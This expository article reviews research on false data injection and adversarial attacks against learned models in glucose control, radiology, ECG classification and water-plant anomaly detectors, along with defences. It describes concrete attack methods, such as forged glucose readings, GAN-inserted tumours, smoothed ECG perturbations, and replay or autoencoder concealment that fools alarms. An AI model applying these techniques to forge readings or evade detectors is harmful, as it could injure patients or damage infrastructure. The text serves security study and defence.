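The attacker could change only the monitor's readings, but could see the genuine finger-prick results, meals and insulin doses on a compromised phone. The researchers call this a black-box attack, but the search program ranked possible false readings by their effect on the model's error, so a real attacker would need a way to try readings on the model or on a close copy.

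The false readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting attack and between 180 and 499 mg/dL in the after-meal attack. The upper limit was the highest value in the patients' records, which kept the readings physically possible. An attack succeeded when the model predicted high glucose for a patient whose true level was normal or low.

| True glucose | False readings | Success for least vulnerable patient | Success for most vulnerable patient |
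|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Above 125 mg/dL (fasting) | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | Above 180 mg/dL (after a meal) | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Above 125 mg/dL (fasting) | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | Above 180 mg/dL (after a meal) | 28.0% | 100% |

The attacker had to change the readings by a large amount. To make a patient at 100 mg/dL appear high after a meal, the attacker had to add at least 80 mg/dL, and a reading of 60 mg/dL had to triple. Any useful model should predict high glucose when its main input is high, so the successful attacks mostly show that the model depended on its sensor.

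For one patient with normal glucose after a meal, the attack failed 55.8% of the time even though the attacker had raised readings above 180. Elnawawy and colleagues hypothesize that some patients' richer histories produced models that were harder to attack. They attribute the fasting attack's higher success to the smaller change it required.

The experiment ended with the prediction, without calculating an insulin dose or simulating the body's response, so the paper's warning about a fatal overdose is an inference.

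### A real sensor and a simulated patient

Bird and colleagues tested more of the loop, using a commercial glucose sensor in a small chamber. Two pumps mixed glucose and salt solutions to match the glucose level of a simulated patient. The sensor's readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller. A simulator then calculated how the controller's dose would affect the patient, and the pumps adjusted the mixture. This cycle repeated every minute. The sensor responded to a change in the mixture after about 2.4 minutes, which the researchers considered acceptable because glucose sensing in the body is also delayed.

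To measure the sensor's accuracy, they used the mean absolute relative difference, which is the average of

|sensor reading − true glucose| ÷ true glucose

In three runs with a simulated adult who ate a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the average error was 3.6%. Bird and colleagues then used their own phone app to replace the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of each run. The average error rose to 18.8%, and OpenAPS increased the insulin dose, which spiked about 100 minutes into the run. They conclude that such an attack could become life-threatening if nobody noticed it. However, they report only a larger dose, not a dangerously low glucose level in the simulated patient.

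The average error of 18.8% is below the 20% limit that Bird and colleagues cite as a clinical standard for these sensors, but it doesn't show whether the readings were too high or too low. A sensor that reads 19% too high half the time and 19% too low the other half has the same average error as one that always reads 19% too high, but only the second keeps pushing the insulin dose up. The average also includes moments when the attack briefly failed and the true reading came through, so the successfully forged readings were off by more than 18.8% on average.

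Glucose sensors usually shut down when their readings become implausible or change too quickly. The attacked sensor kept working throughout, despite the jumps between false and true readings. Bird and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

Unlike the 2024 experiment, the rig used real sensor hardware and a real wireless connection. It had no physical insulin pump, and the attack results come from three repeats with one simulated adult. These results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed or how different patients would respond.

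### What learning adds to the danger

OpenAPS calculates doses with predefined equations rather than a learned model. False readings are therefore dangerous for any controller that relies on them, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Learning makes the effect of a false glucose reading harder to predict. If a system calculates doses with fixed equations, engineers can work out which dose a false reading will produce and set limits accordingly. They have to measure the effect on a learned predictor, and in the 2024 experiment the effect varied widely between patients under the same kind of attack.

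Like image models, a learned glucose predictor might also react strongly to small changes that would barely affect a simple rule, but neither experiment tested this. An attacker would probably have to change each glucose reading more than each pixel in an image, because a glucose predictor has far fewer inputs across which small changes can add up. An hour of readings taken every five minutes contains only 12 values, compared with the 10,000 pixels in the earlier stop-sign calculation.

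Elnawawy and colleagues note that many medical systems retrain periodically on recent patient data, so false readings could also poison the model. A controller with fixed equations does not have this problem unless it adjusts its settings based on past readings.

Learning could also provide some protection. The LSTM received genuine meal and insulin data along with the false readings, which may be why some attacks failed. Researchers could test this by sending the same false readings to a learned controller and a rule-based one in a rig like Bird and colleagues', then comparing the doses. Neither team made this comparison.

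### Checking readings before they affect the dose

A separate program can inspect each reading before it reaches the predictor. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the 2024 study's team, tested this approach with anomaly detectors. These programs learn what normal data looks like and flag whatever does not fit. If a detector flags a reading, the patient can review it or the sensor can measure again.

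People's normal patterns differ so much that a detector trained on everyone may accept almost any pattern as normal. *ROAST* therefore trains the detector on patients whose predictions the attack affects least, using their normal data and some attacked examples. Compared with training on all patients, this increased the share of attacks detected by an average of 16.2% in black-box tests and 3.93% in white-box tests across glucose data from 12 patients and two sets of hospital records.

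In the tests, the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for false readings that mislead the predictor and get past the detector, so the reported gains might not hold against them.

Another option is to learn the normal patterns of a single patient. Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, did this for vital signs. Their program predicts the next measurements and looks for unusual differences from those that arrive. It had a false alarm rate of 3.6%, compared with 9.2% and 35.1% for two simpler methods. The data came from one person and did not include glucose, so the result may not apply to other patients or to glucose readings.

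Even a false alarm rate of 3.6% could be a burden. A glucose system that checked every five minutes would run 288 checks a day and raise about ten false alarms. Patients might start to ignore the alarms, or lose the benefit of automatic dosing if each one paused the pump.

A finger-prick test measures blood glucose without relying on the sensor or its wireless link. The FDA recommends one when a sensor reading does not match a person's symptoms. This advice helps only if the person notices symptoms, which is less likely during sleep.

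### Faulty sensors have already harmed people

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system, but faulty sensors have been linked to deaths. In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low glucose readings, which can lead people to skip insulin or eat more carbohydrate than they need.

Bird and colleagues cite 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths from this fault. The figures match the FDA's first alert, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, which covers reports up to 14 November 2025. The FDA's later *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The agency placed the recall in its most serious class in February 2026. Abbott reported these cases as associated with the fault, which does not prove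 that a false reading caused each one.

According to MedTech Dive, the problem came from one production line. Abbott's warning covered about three million sensors in the United States, where 57 of the first 736 reported events and none of the deaths occurred.

The two experiments instead made readings falsely high. The 2024 recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors is a closer match because those sensors could also read too high. The FDA recorded two injuries and no deaths for that recall, but it involved only three production lots, so the lower number does not mean that false high readings are safer.

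These recalls show that patients can act on false readings for long enough to suffer serious harm, but not how likely an attack is. An attack over a short-range wireless link would usually affect one person, rather than the thousands a manufacturing fault can affect at once, but the attacker could choose the victim and the moment. Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, revealed in 2013 that he had had the wireless function of his implanted heart device switched off because he feared such an attack.

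### Weaknesses in another maker's accessory

A company that secures its own app may still receive false data from another company's device. DreaMed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor from different companies and with any approved conventional meter. Patients also choose their own phones. An app that supported nine monitors, five pumps and 20 phones would have 900 possible combinations, and its maker could not easily test them all.

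Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States to see how common such exposure is. The devices came from 13 medical specialties and included products for hospitals and homes. For each device, they identified or estimated the type of learned model, looked for published attacks on that type, and searched for known security flaws in compatible accessories and connections.

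They found a published attack for every type of model and, for nine of the 20 devices, a known flaw in a compatible accessory. The three diabetes products in the review were not among the nine, but they relied on Bluetooth, internet or cloud connections that attackers might exploit instead. One device for detecting diabetic eye disease had undergone a security assessment of its software, but not of the compatible camera. The camera came with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known flaws.

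The review included no attacks on the devices themselves, and some of its matches are uncertain because manufacturers reveal so little. For the diabetes app BlueStar, it listed a type of network mostly used for images. A year later, Mitra and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the review, made a best guess that the app used a method based on decision trees. A published attack on one of these methods might not apply to the other. In their own table of 15 devices, Mitra and colleagues judged 11 to be open to false data injection, again based on known flaws rather than attacks on the products.

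Standard methods for assessing risk can miss these dangers because they usually examine one component or flaw at a time. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker read data on a phone may seem minor compared with one that lets the attacker change a glucose meter's readings. Together they are worse than either alone, because the attacker can use the meal times and insulin doses on the phone to choose believable false readings. Elnawawy and colleagues examined several common methods:

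- **STRIDE**, a Microsoft method, sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. It would label every change to a glucose reading as tampering, whether it happened in the meter, on the wireless link or on the phone, and would not show how the change led to a wrong dose.
- **FMEA**, short for failure modes and effects analysis, asks how each component could fail and what would follow. It can identify a faulty meter but does not trace how a weakness there would alter the learned model's prediction.
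- **CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of individual software flaws. It can give the same rating to a flaw that shuts down a website and one that shuts down an insulin system.

Some of these gaps depend on how people use the methods. CVSS lets analysts adjust a score for the setting in which a device is used, and a team using STRIDE could include the meter and phone in its analysis. But the team would first have to know which accessories patients use, and each manufacturer usually assesses only its own product.

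Mitra and colleagues propose analysing the whole system, including its accessories and users, and working backwards from a dangerous action, such as an unnecessary insulin dose, to every fault or attack that could cause it. They also found some improvement in what manufacturers disclose. In the 2024 study, more than 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessment or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. By April 2025, the corresponding figure was just over 65% of devices. A company may have made an assessment without describing it in its public summary.

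The number of devices that need such an analysis has tripled since the 2024 study drew its sample, when the FDA listed 521 AI-enabled devices. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, including 1,230 in radiology, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Few of these devices have been tested for their effect on patients, even without an attacker involved. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices authorised up to December 2025 with studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

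## Tampered medical scans and heart recordings

Hospitals use learned models to help doctors interpret scans and heart recordings. An attacker who can alter these files can cause a wrong diagnosis in two ways. The first is to change the apparent medical content, for example by adding a realistic tumour to a scan of healthy lungs, so that a doctor and a model may both report cancer. The second is to make an adversarial example, a file altered so slightly that a doctor still sees healthy tissue but the model reports disease.

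Both are false data injection, like the false glucose readings. A doctor who checks the model's answer against the image has a good chance of catching the second kind, but not the first.

### Adding and removing lung tumours

A CT scanner combines X-rays of the body taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image and sends it to the hospital's archive, where a radiologist retrieves it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed how an attacker could alter the image before the radiologist sees it. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for them to pass as real.

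A lung scan can contain more than 157 million points, too many for such a network to generate at once. So the program cut out a small cube, blanked its centre and had the generator fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A generator trained only on cubes containing growths 10 to 16 millimetres wide filled the gap with a growth of similar size, while one trained on cubes with nothing larger than harmless specks filled it with healthy-looking tissue. The program then matched the cube's graininess to the scan's and put the cube back.

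The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting tumours from other patients into ten scans. A radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong grain.

To test whether an attacker could reach the scans, the researchers entered a hospital's radiology department at night, with the hospital's permission, and connected a small device between the CT scanner and the archive. Connecting it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. The archive's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals using its software did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

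### How radiologists judged the altered scans

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each examined 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. For the first 80 scans, they did not know that the study involved forgery. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one noticed anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been.

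The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for forgeries in the other 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. These rates are rough estimates, based on 9 and 13 errors in 15 judgements (three radiologists, five scans of each kind). Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, apparently because it counts a lung-cancer model, which misdiagnosed every tampered scan, as a fourth reader. The warning also made the radiologists suspect some genuine scans.

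*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar attack on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The researchers trained a model to detect cancer and used GANs to add or remove cancerous tissue in the images. The alterations reversed the model's answer for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had classified correctly. Removing cancer worked for 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked for 209 of 319. The model already missed about 40% of real cancers, so its tendency to answer "no cancer" may explain part of the difference.

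A better model would not necessarily resist this attack. If an altered mammogram no longer shows a tumour, "no cancer" correctly describes the image, even though the patient still has cancer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen cancer image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It did so 82% of the time with real images and 94% of the time with forged ones, so it was better at telling forged cancer from forged healthy tissue than at telling the real ones apart.

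Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real mammograms from fakes in a set that was half fake. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and judged a new set. The table shows how many images of each kind they identified correctly.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
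|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training helped two radiologists find more fakes, but one of them then recognised fewer than half of the real images as real. The least experienced radiologist got worse at finding fakes. Zhou and colleagues think that better training could still be useful, and that some false alarms would be acceptable in exchange for catching attacks.

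The number of false alarms for each forgery caught depends on how rare forgeries are. Before training, the most successful radiologist found 71% of the fakes but called 6% of the real images fake. Among 10,000 mammograms with one forgery, this radiologist would raise about 600 false alarms and have a 71% chance of catching the forgery. In ordinary work, a radiologist who rarely expects a fake would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries.

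### Newer forgeries

More recent tests have used X-rays that AI generated from scratch. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des radios générées par IA bien difficiles à repérer* reports on an international study in the journal *Radiology*. When nobody had warned the radiologists, only 41% of them noticed the fakes. Once they knew that some images were fake, they classified 70% to 75% of the images correctly. Radiologists at every level of experience had difficulty.

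These figures do not show how often such an X-ray would cause a wrong diagnosis in a hospital. A doctor can compare the X-ray with the patient's notes and earlier images, and Zhou and colleagues expect this to reveal when the whole image has been replaced. Altering one part of a genuine scan leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy intact, so the comparison is less likely to help, especially if the fake tumour appears to be new.

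A forger can avoid the comparison by using the image outside the hospital. For example, a dishonest researcher can submit a fake biomedical image to a journal without breaking into a hospital. *Generative AI Forgeries Fool Experts and Automated Detectors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that peer reviewers can no longer reliably spot such images.

### Heart recordings that mislead only the model

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage that changes over time. Some watches and implanted devices can record ECGs, producing far more than doctors could examine. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a neural network that had won a 2017 competition to classify heart rhythms. The network classified recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a disorder that can lead to stroke), another rhythm or noise, with 88%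 accuracy.

The usual way to make an adversarial example is to change each value slightly up or down. In a photograph this may look like faint grain, but in an ECG it creates square steps that a heart would not produce. Two clinical specialists identified 95% of the recordings altered this way. The researchers therefore smoothed the changes by replacing each one with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

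Smoothing a finished attack can erase it. Suppose an attack changes three successive values by +1, −1 and +1, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The smoothed change in the middle is

¼ × 1 + ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0

In a white-box attack, Han and colleagues avoided this by including the smoothing in the search. Their program tried changes, smoothed them, measured the effect on the network's error and adjusted the changes to increase that error.

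The attack made the network misclassify 74% of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. The two specialists judged that 98.6% of the altered recordings belonged to the same class as the originals. They correctly told the altered recordings from the originals 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

*ECGadv* (2019) suggests why doctors are harder to mislead. Three cardiologists gave altered recordings the same diagnoses as the originals, probably because they relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. They thought the small irregularities might come from the instrument.

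The changes do not have to be exact. Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered recording 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network misclassified all 1,000. However, they used stored recordings and did not test whether an attacker could insert the changes into a working watch or heart monitor.

Small changes can also mislead medical image models. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, an attack reduced a model's accuracy on breast tissue images from 98.90% to 10.99%. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a transfer attack for medical images that concentrates on the diseased area.

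### Defences that make networks disagree

One defence, adversarial training, adds altered examples to the training data. Han and colleagues warned that it protects only against known kinds of attack. Another defence averages the answers of several networks, but networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so one attack may fool them all.

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to give the networks different weaknesses. Each network converts a recording into a set of internal values, called features, before it classifies the rhythm. The researchers measured how well a linear formula could predict one network's features from another's:

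R² = 1 − (variation the formula fails to predict ÷ total variation)

If R² is close to 1, the two networks extract nearly the same information. One method, decorrelation, penalised high R² values during training, which pushed the networks to use different features. A second method, frequency partitioning, gave each network a different range of the signal's frequencies.

The researchers tested the networks with Han and colleagues' smoothed attack, adapted to target all of them at once. The table shows how often the networks' combined answer was correct. The mild attack has the same strength as the original, and the strong one allows changes five times as large. The last two columns come from a harder task with 12 channels and nine classes, which uses a different scale for attack strength.

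| Training method | One channel, no attack | One channel, mild attack | One channel, strong attack | 12 channels, no attack | 12 channels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| Decorrelation | 84.4% | 68.5% | 12.1% | 79.7% | 6.9% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 80.3% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
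| Decorrelation and adversarial training | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% | 33.2% |

Decorrelation alone gave little protection. Adding adversarial training helped much more, but on the 12-channel task it reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings by about 22 percentage points. A hospital would therefore get less accurate results even if no one attacked it.

Decorrelation with partitioning rarely produced the right answer under the strong one-channel attack or the 12-channel attack, but it often revealed that something was wrong. If one network is confident that a rhythm is normal and another is confident that it is atrial fibrillation, the system can flag the disagreement. Under the strong one-channel attack, the share of wrong answers flagged as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 17% with ordinary training to 67% with decorrelation and partitioning. Doctors could then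 review the flagged recordings, which should work well against changes that mislead only the model, as long as the hospital has enough doctors.

### Who would alter a scan, and has anyone done it?

Mirsky and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds a tumour to a politician's scan to end a campaign, or who removes one from a patient's scan to kill the patient. A criminal might alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand money to reveal which ones. A patient could also commit insurance fraud by adding a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan.

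*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., 2019) focuses on people who already have a financial reason to influence an insurer's decision. Some American clinics bill for more expensive services than they provided, and insurers increasingly use learned models to check claims. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a model classifies a photograph of it as malignant, a clinic could alter the photograph to get paid. In the researchers' test, a change too small to see switched a model's answer from benign, with more than 99% confidence, to malignant, with 100% confidence. A drug company could similarly alter images taken after treatment to make a trial look successful.

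Some motives for tampering are less clearly dishonest. A doctor might word a patient's record to keep a model from blocking a painkiller that the patient badly needs. Rotating a photograph can also change a model's output, so a dermatologist could get a different result by turning the camera.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although manipulating billing codes was common. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because no insurers or regulators were known to use image models for approvals. Finlayson also thought that attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, because few people seemed motivated to hack pacemakers even though researchers had known how for more than a decade.

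Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that no published data exists on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen nevertheless believes such attacks have increased greatly since 2000. A successful forgery would leave a believable scan and a matching diagnosis, so a hospital might never discover it.

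Attackers do reach hospital networks. The same article cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. But criminals who can extort a hospital by locking its files have little need to forge a scan.

### What a digital signature can prove

A digital signature lets a hospital check whether an image has changed since the scanner signed it. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one point in the scan changes the fingerprint, and an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file. The check would expose both an added tumour and an invisible adversarial change. A signature can detect changes made later in the archive, which network encryption cannot.

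A valid signature does not prove that an image or recording is accurate. An attacker who controls a scanner's computer can alter an image before the computer signs it. A loose electrode can distort an ECG before the device signs the recording, and a signature on a photograph of a mole does not show whether the dermatologist chose a misleading angle. Scanners may also use AI to construct the image from raw measurements, and Healthcare in Europe warns that this can add or remove artefacts. If the scanner signs the image after these errors occur, the signature will still be valid.

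The protection also depends on someone checking the signature. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already allowed signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoît Desjardins urges manufacturers to sign images at the source, check the signatures routinely and warn users when one is missing or cannot be verified.

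Desjardins also co-wrote the current American guidelines, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the guidelines recommend encryption, backups, firewalls, regular updates and limits on which programs can run. They also advise hospitals to restrict physical access, train staff and prepare teams to respond to attacks. Restricting access and encrypting the network would each have made the CT interception harder. Four of the authors presented the guidelines at a conference in 2026, where they also warned against loading images from discs or USB drives without checking them first.

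Radiology Business reports that Desjardins and colleagues advise radiologists who suspect an image has been altered to compare it with the patient's earlier images and medical history. If the patient has no earlier scans, repeating the scan could provide an independent check, but only if the attacker cannot alter the new one too.

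## Hiding from learned alarms in industrial plants

In a waterworks or factory, a learned model can serve as a security alarm that checks the plant's readings for signs of tampering, rather than doing part of the machine's ordinary work as it does in a car or hospital. An attacker who can already manipulate pumps and valves must then also keep the readings from setting off the alarm.

Attackers had to hide from alarms before alarms used machine learning. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and falsified the reported sensor readings to hide the change. Falsifying the readings was false data injection, as it was with the false glucose readings.

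### How the alarm learns what is normal

Plants have long records of normal operation and very few of attacks, so engineers usually train an anomaly detector on normal data alone. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes all the current readings into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs them. Other designs predict the next readings from recent ones. Either way, the model learns how the sensors normally vary together. For each sensor, the detector computes

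r = |x − x̂|

where x is the reading and x̂ is the model's reconstruction or prediction. It raises an alarm when the error r passes a threshold.

A water tank shows what this can catch. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, give the relation that any such tank obeys:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Suppose the tank's floor area is 10 square metres, the inflow is 50 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 30. In six minutes the level rises by (50 − 30) × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.2 metres, from 3.0 to 3.2. A detector trained on this tank's records would predict about 3.2 metres without being given the formula. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.05 metres.

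An attacker who wants the tank to overflow makes the level sensor keep reporting 3.0 metres. That level is normal, but the predicted level is 3.2, so the error is |3.0 − 3.2| = 0.2 and the alarm sounds. If the attacker also changes both flow readings to 40, the predicted level is 3.0 and the error is zero. All three readings then look normal and are consistent with one another, while the water rises two metres an hour.

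An attacker can also avoid detection by falsifying readings gradually. If the attacker makes the reported level rise by 0.16 metres every six minutes instead of 0.2, each error is only 0.04 metres, because each prediction starts from the last false reading. After an hour, the reported level is 0.4 metres too low. Some detectors add up small errors over time to catch this. One such method, CUSUM, did poorly against gradual attacks in a simulated fluoride-dosing process, according to *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025). PASAD, which looks for changes in the structure of a signal, was more reliable.

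### Concealing an attack while it happens

Erba and colleagues tested how well an attacker could forge such readings in water-distribution systems with dozens of sensors. They used data from BATADAL, a simulated town network with 43 sensor and equipment signals, and WADI, a real test installation in Singapore, from which they used 82 signals. In both, small computers called controllers operate the pumps and valves and send reports to a central system, where the detector runs. The attacker alters these reports on the way.

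The strongest attacker could read and change every signal. A weaker one could read everything but change only some signals, and the weakest could read and change only those of a single controller. The researchers compared three ways of concealing an attack:

- Replay sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day.
- A white-box search uses a copy of the detector. It finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats until the alarm would stay silent.
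- A black-box method trains the attacker's own autoencoder on intercepted normal readings. This network then converts the readings produced by the attack into ones that resemble normal operation.

The table shows the share of attack time that the detector flagged. In the last two rows, the attacker could read all signals but alter only those of one controller.

| Signals altered | Data | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box network |
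|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| All | WADI | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| One controller's | BATADAL | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| One controller's | WADI | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old readings for every signal works best because genuine readings agree with one another, and it takes no computing. Replaying only some signals can put old readings next to new ones that contradict them, as with the false tank level. In one BATADAL test, partial replay set off more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 signals. But replaying one controller's signals in BATADAL cut detection from 60% to 36%, so Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails below 95% of the signals is too general.

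With only 16 hours of normal WADI data, the black-box network reduced detection to 24% when the attacker could alter every signal. It also worked against two other kinds of neural detector and took about five milliseconds per set of readings, fast enough for a plant that reports every second. In a live test at WADI, the researchers manipulated the equipment in five ways. The detector caught four of these manipulations without concealment and none when the researchers used either of the two computed methods to hide them. The attacker in this test could alter every signal, so the test does not show that control of one substation would have been enough to hide the manipulations.

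### The test plant behind much of the research

Many studies in this field use data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its six treatment stages produce about five gallons of clean water a minute, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026). The main dataset, from 2015, records 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. Researchers count the attacks differently, usually as 36 or 41.

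One of these attacks lasted almost ten hours and makes up about 65% of all attack time, according to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024). This distorts the usual score, F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attack time flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flagged only the long attack, with no false alarms, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.65. Its F1 would be 0.79 despite missing every other attack. Similarly, Koistinen and colleagues found that an autoencoder had an F1 of 0.72 while detecting five of 41 attacks. When they changed the threshold rule for their own model, it detected 20 attacks instead of 15 and gave fewer false alarms. Yet its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03 because the new rule mostly flagged the start of an attack rather than its whole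 length.

Researchers have also criticized the attacks. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that people designed them by hand and that some had no effect on the plant. *PATH* (2024) reports that a single signal can identify 65% of the abnormal time steps, so a detector can score well without learning how the sensors relate. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly-detection research, says that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark, but most still do. A large fall in F1 on SWaT may mean little more than that an attacker hid one long event.

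### Newer detectors

Several recent detectors are graph neural networks. These learn which sensors are related and assess each one partly from its neighbours' readings. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this reliance on neighbours. The attacker cannot alter the readings of a well-protected sensor, such as a tank's level gauge, but alters those of up to five others by at most 10% of their range. The attacker knows which sensors the model links and can query the model to build a substitute.

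On SWaT, the attack reduced the F1 score of one such detector, GDN, from 0.85 to 0.38. Replacing the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values reduced it to 0.57, though those changes could be much larger than the attack's. The attack aimed to cause false alarms as well as suppress true ones, so the lower score does not measure how often a real attack would have gone unnoticed.

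Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, looked for coordinated changes like the one in the tank example. They used data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where other models estimate the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. One detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The researchers also tested combinations of one to four channels to alter and one part whose estimated condition the change should shift. For 64.7% of these combinations, a small coordinated change could shift the estimate with almost no effect on the detector's error.

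The detector had this weakness because it checked only eight combinations of 85 measured quantities, so many other combinations could change without being noticed. A version that checked all 85 had no complete blind spots. A theoretical blind spot does not guarantee a successful attack. In a separate set of 680 cases covering several versions of the detector, the researchers found 94 in which an actual change made a worn part appear healthier without raising an alarm.

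### Alarms based on physical laws

Engineers can also write down the relations between sensor readings instead of having a model learn them. A physical check might compare a tank's level with its flows, or a pump's flow with the pressure on either side of it. Writing these checks takes expert work for every plant. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) uses an AI agent for this work. The agent proposes equations, tests them on normal data and discards those that do not hold. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty equations and runs without the AI.

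On the BATADAL test attacks, equation-based detectors written by Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.50 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. The difference was largest for four attacks that the competition's organisers had concealed with replayed or shifted readings. Claude's detectors flagged 82% to 99% of the duration of each of these attacks, while none of the other detectors flagged more than 36%.

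Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how much each quantity normally varies. Water levels rise and fall every day with demand, so a learned model does not flag a moderately false level. The pressure difference across a pump at a given flow hardly varies, so a check based on an equation for it can use a much tighter threshold.

These equations link the tank to pumps and neighbouring stations, so an attacker has to forge more readings. The problem in the tank example remains, because the three coordinated readings satisfy the tank's equation exactly. Nobody in this test deliberately tried to fool the equations. The equations also mostly missed an attack that falsified a level on its way to a controller while the level reported to the control room stayed normal.

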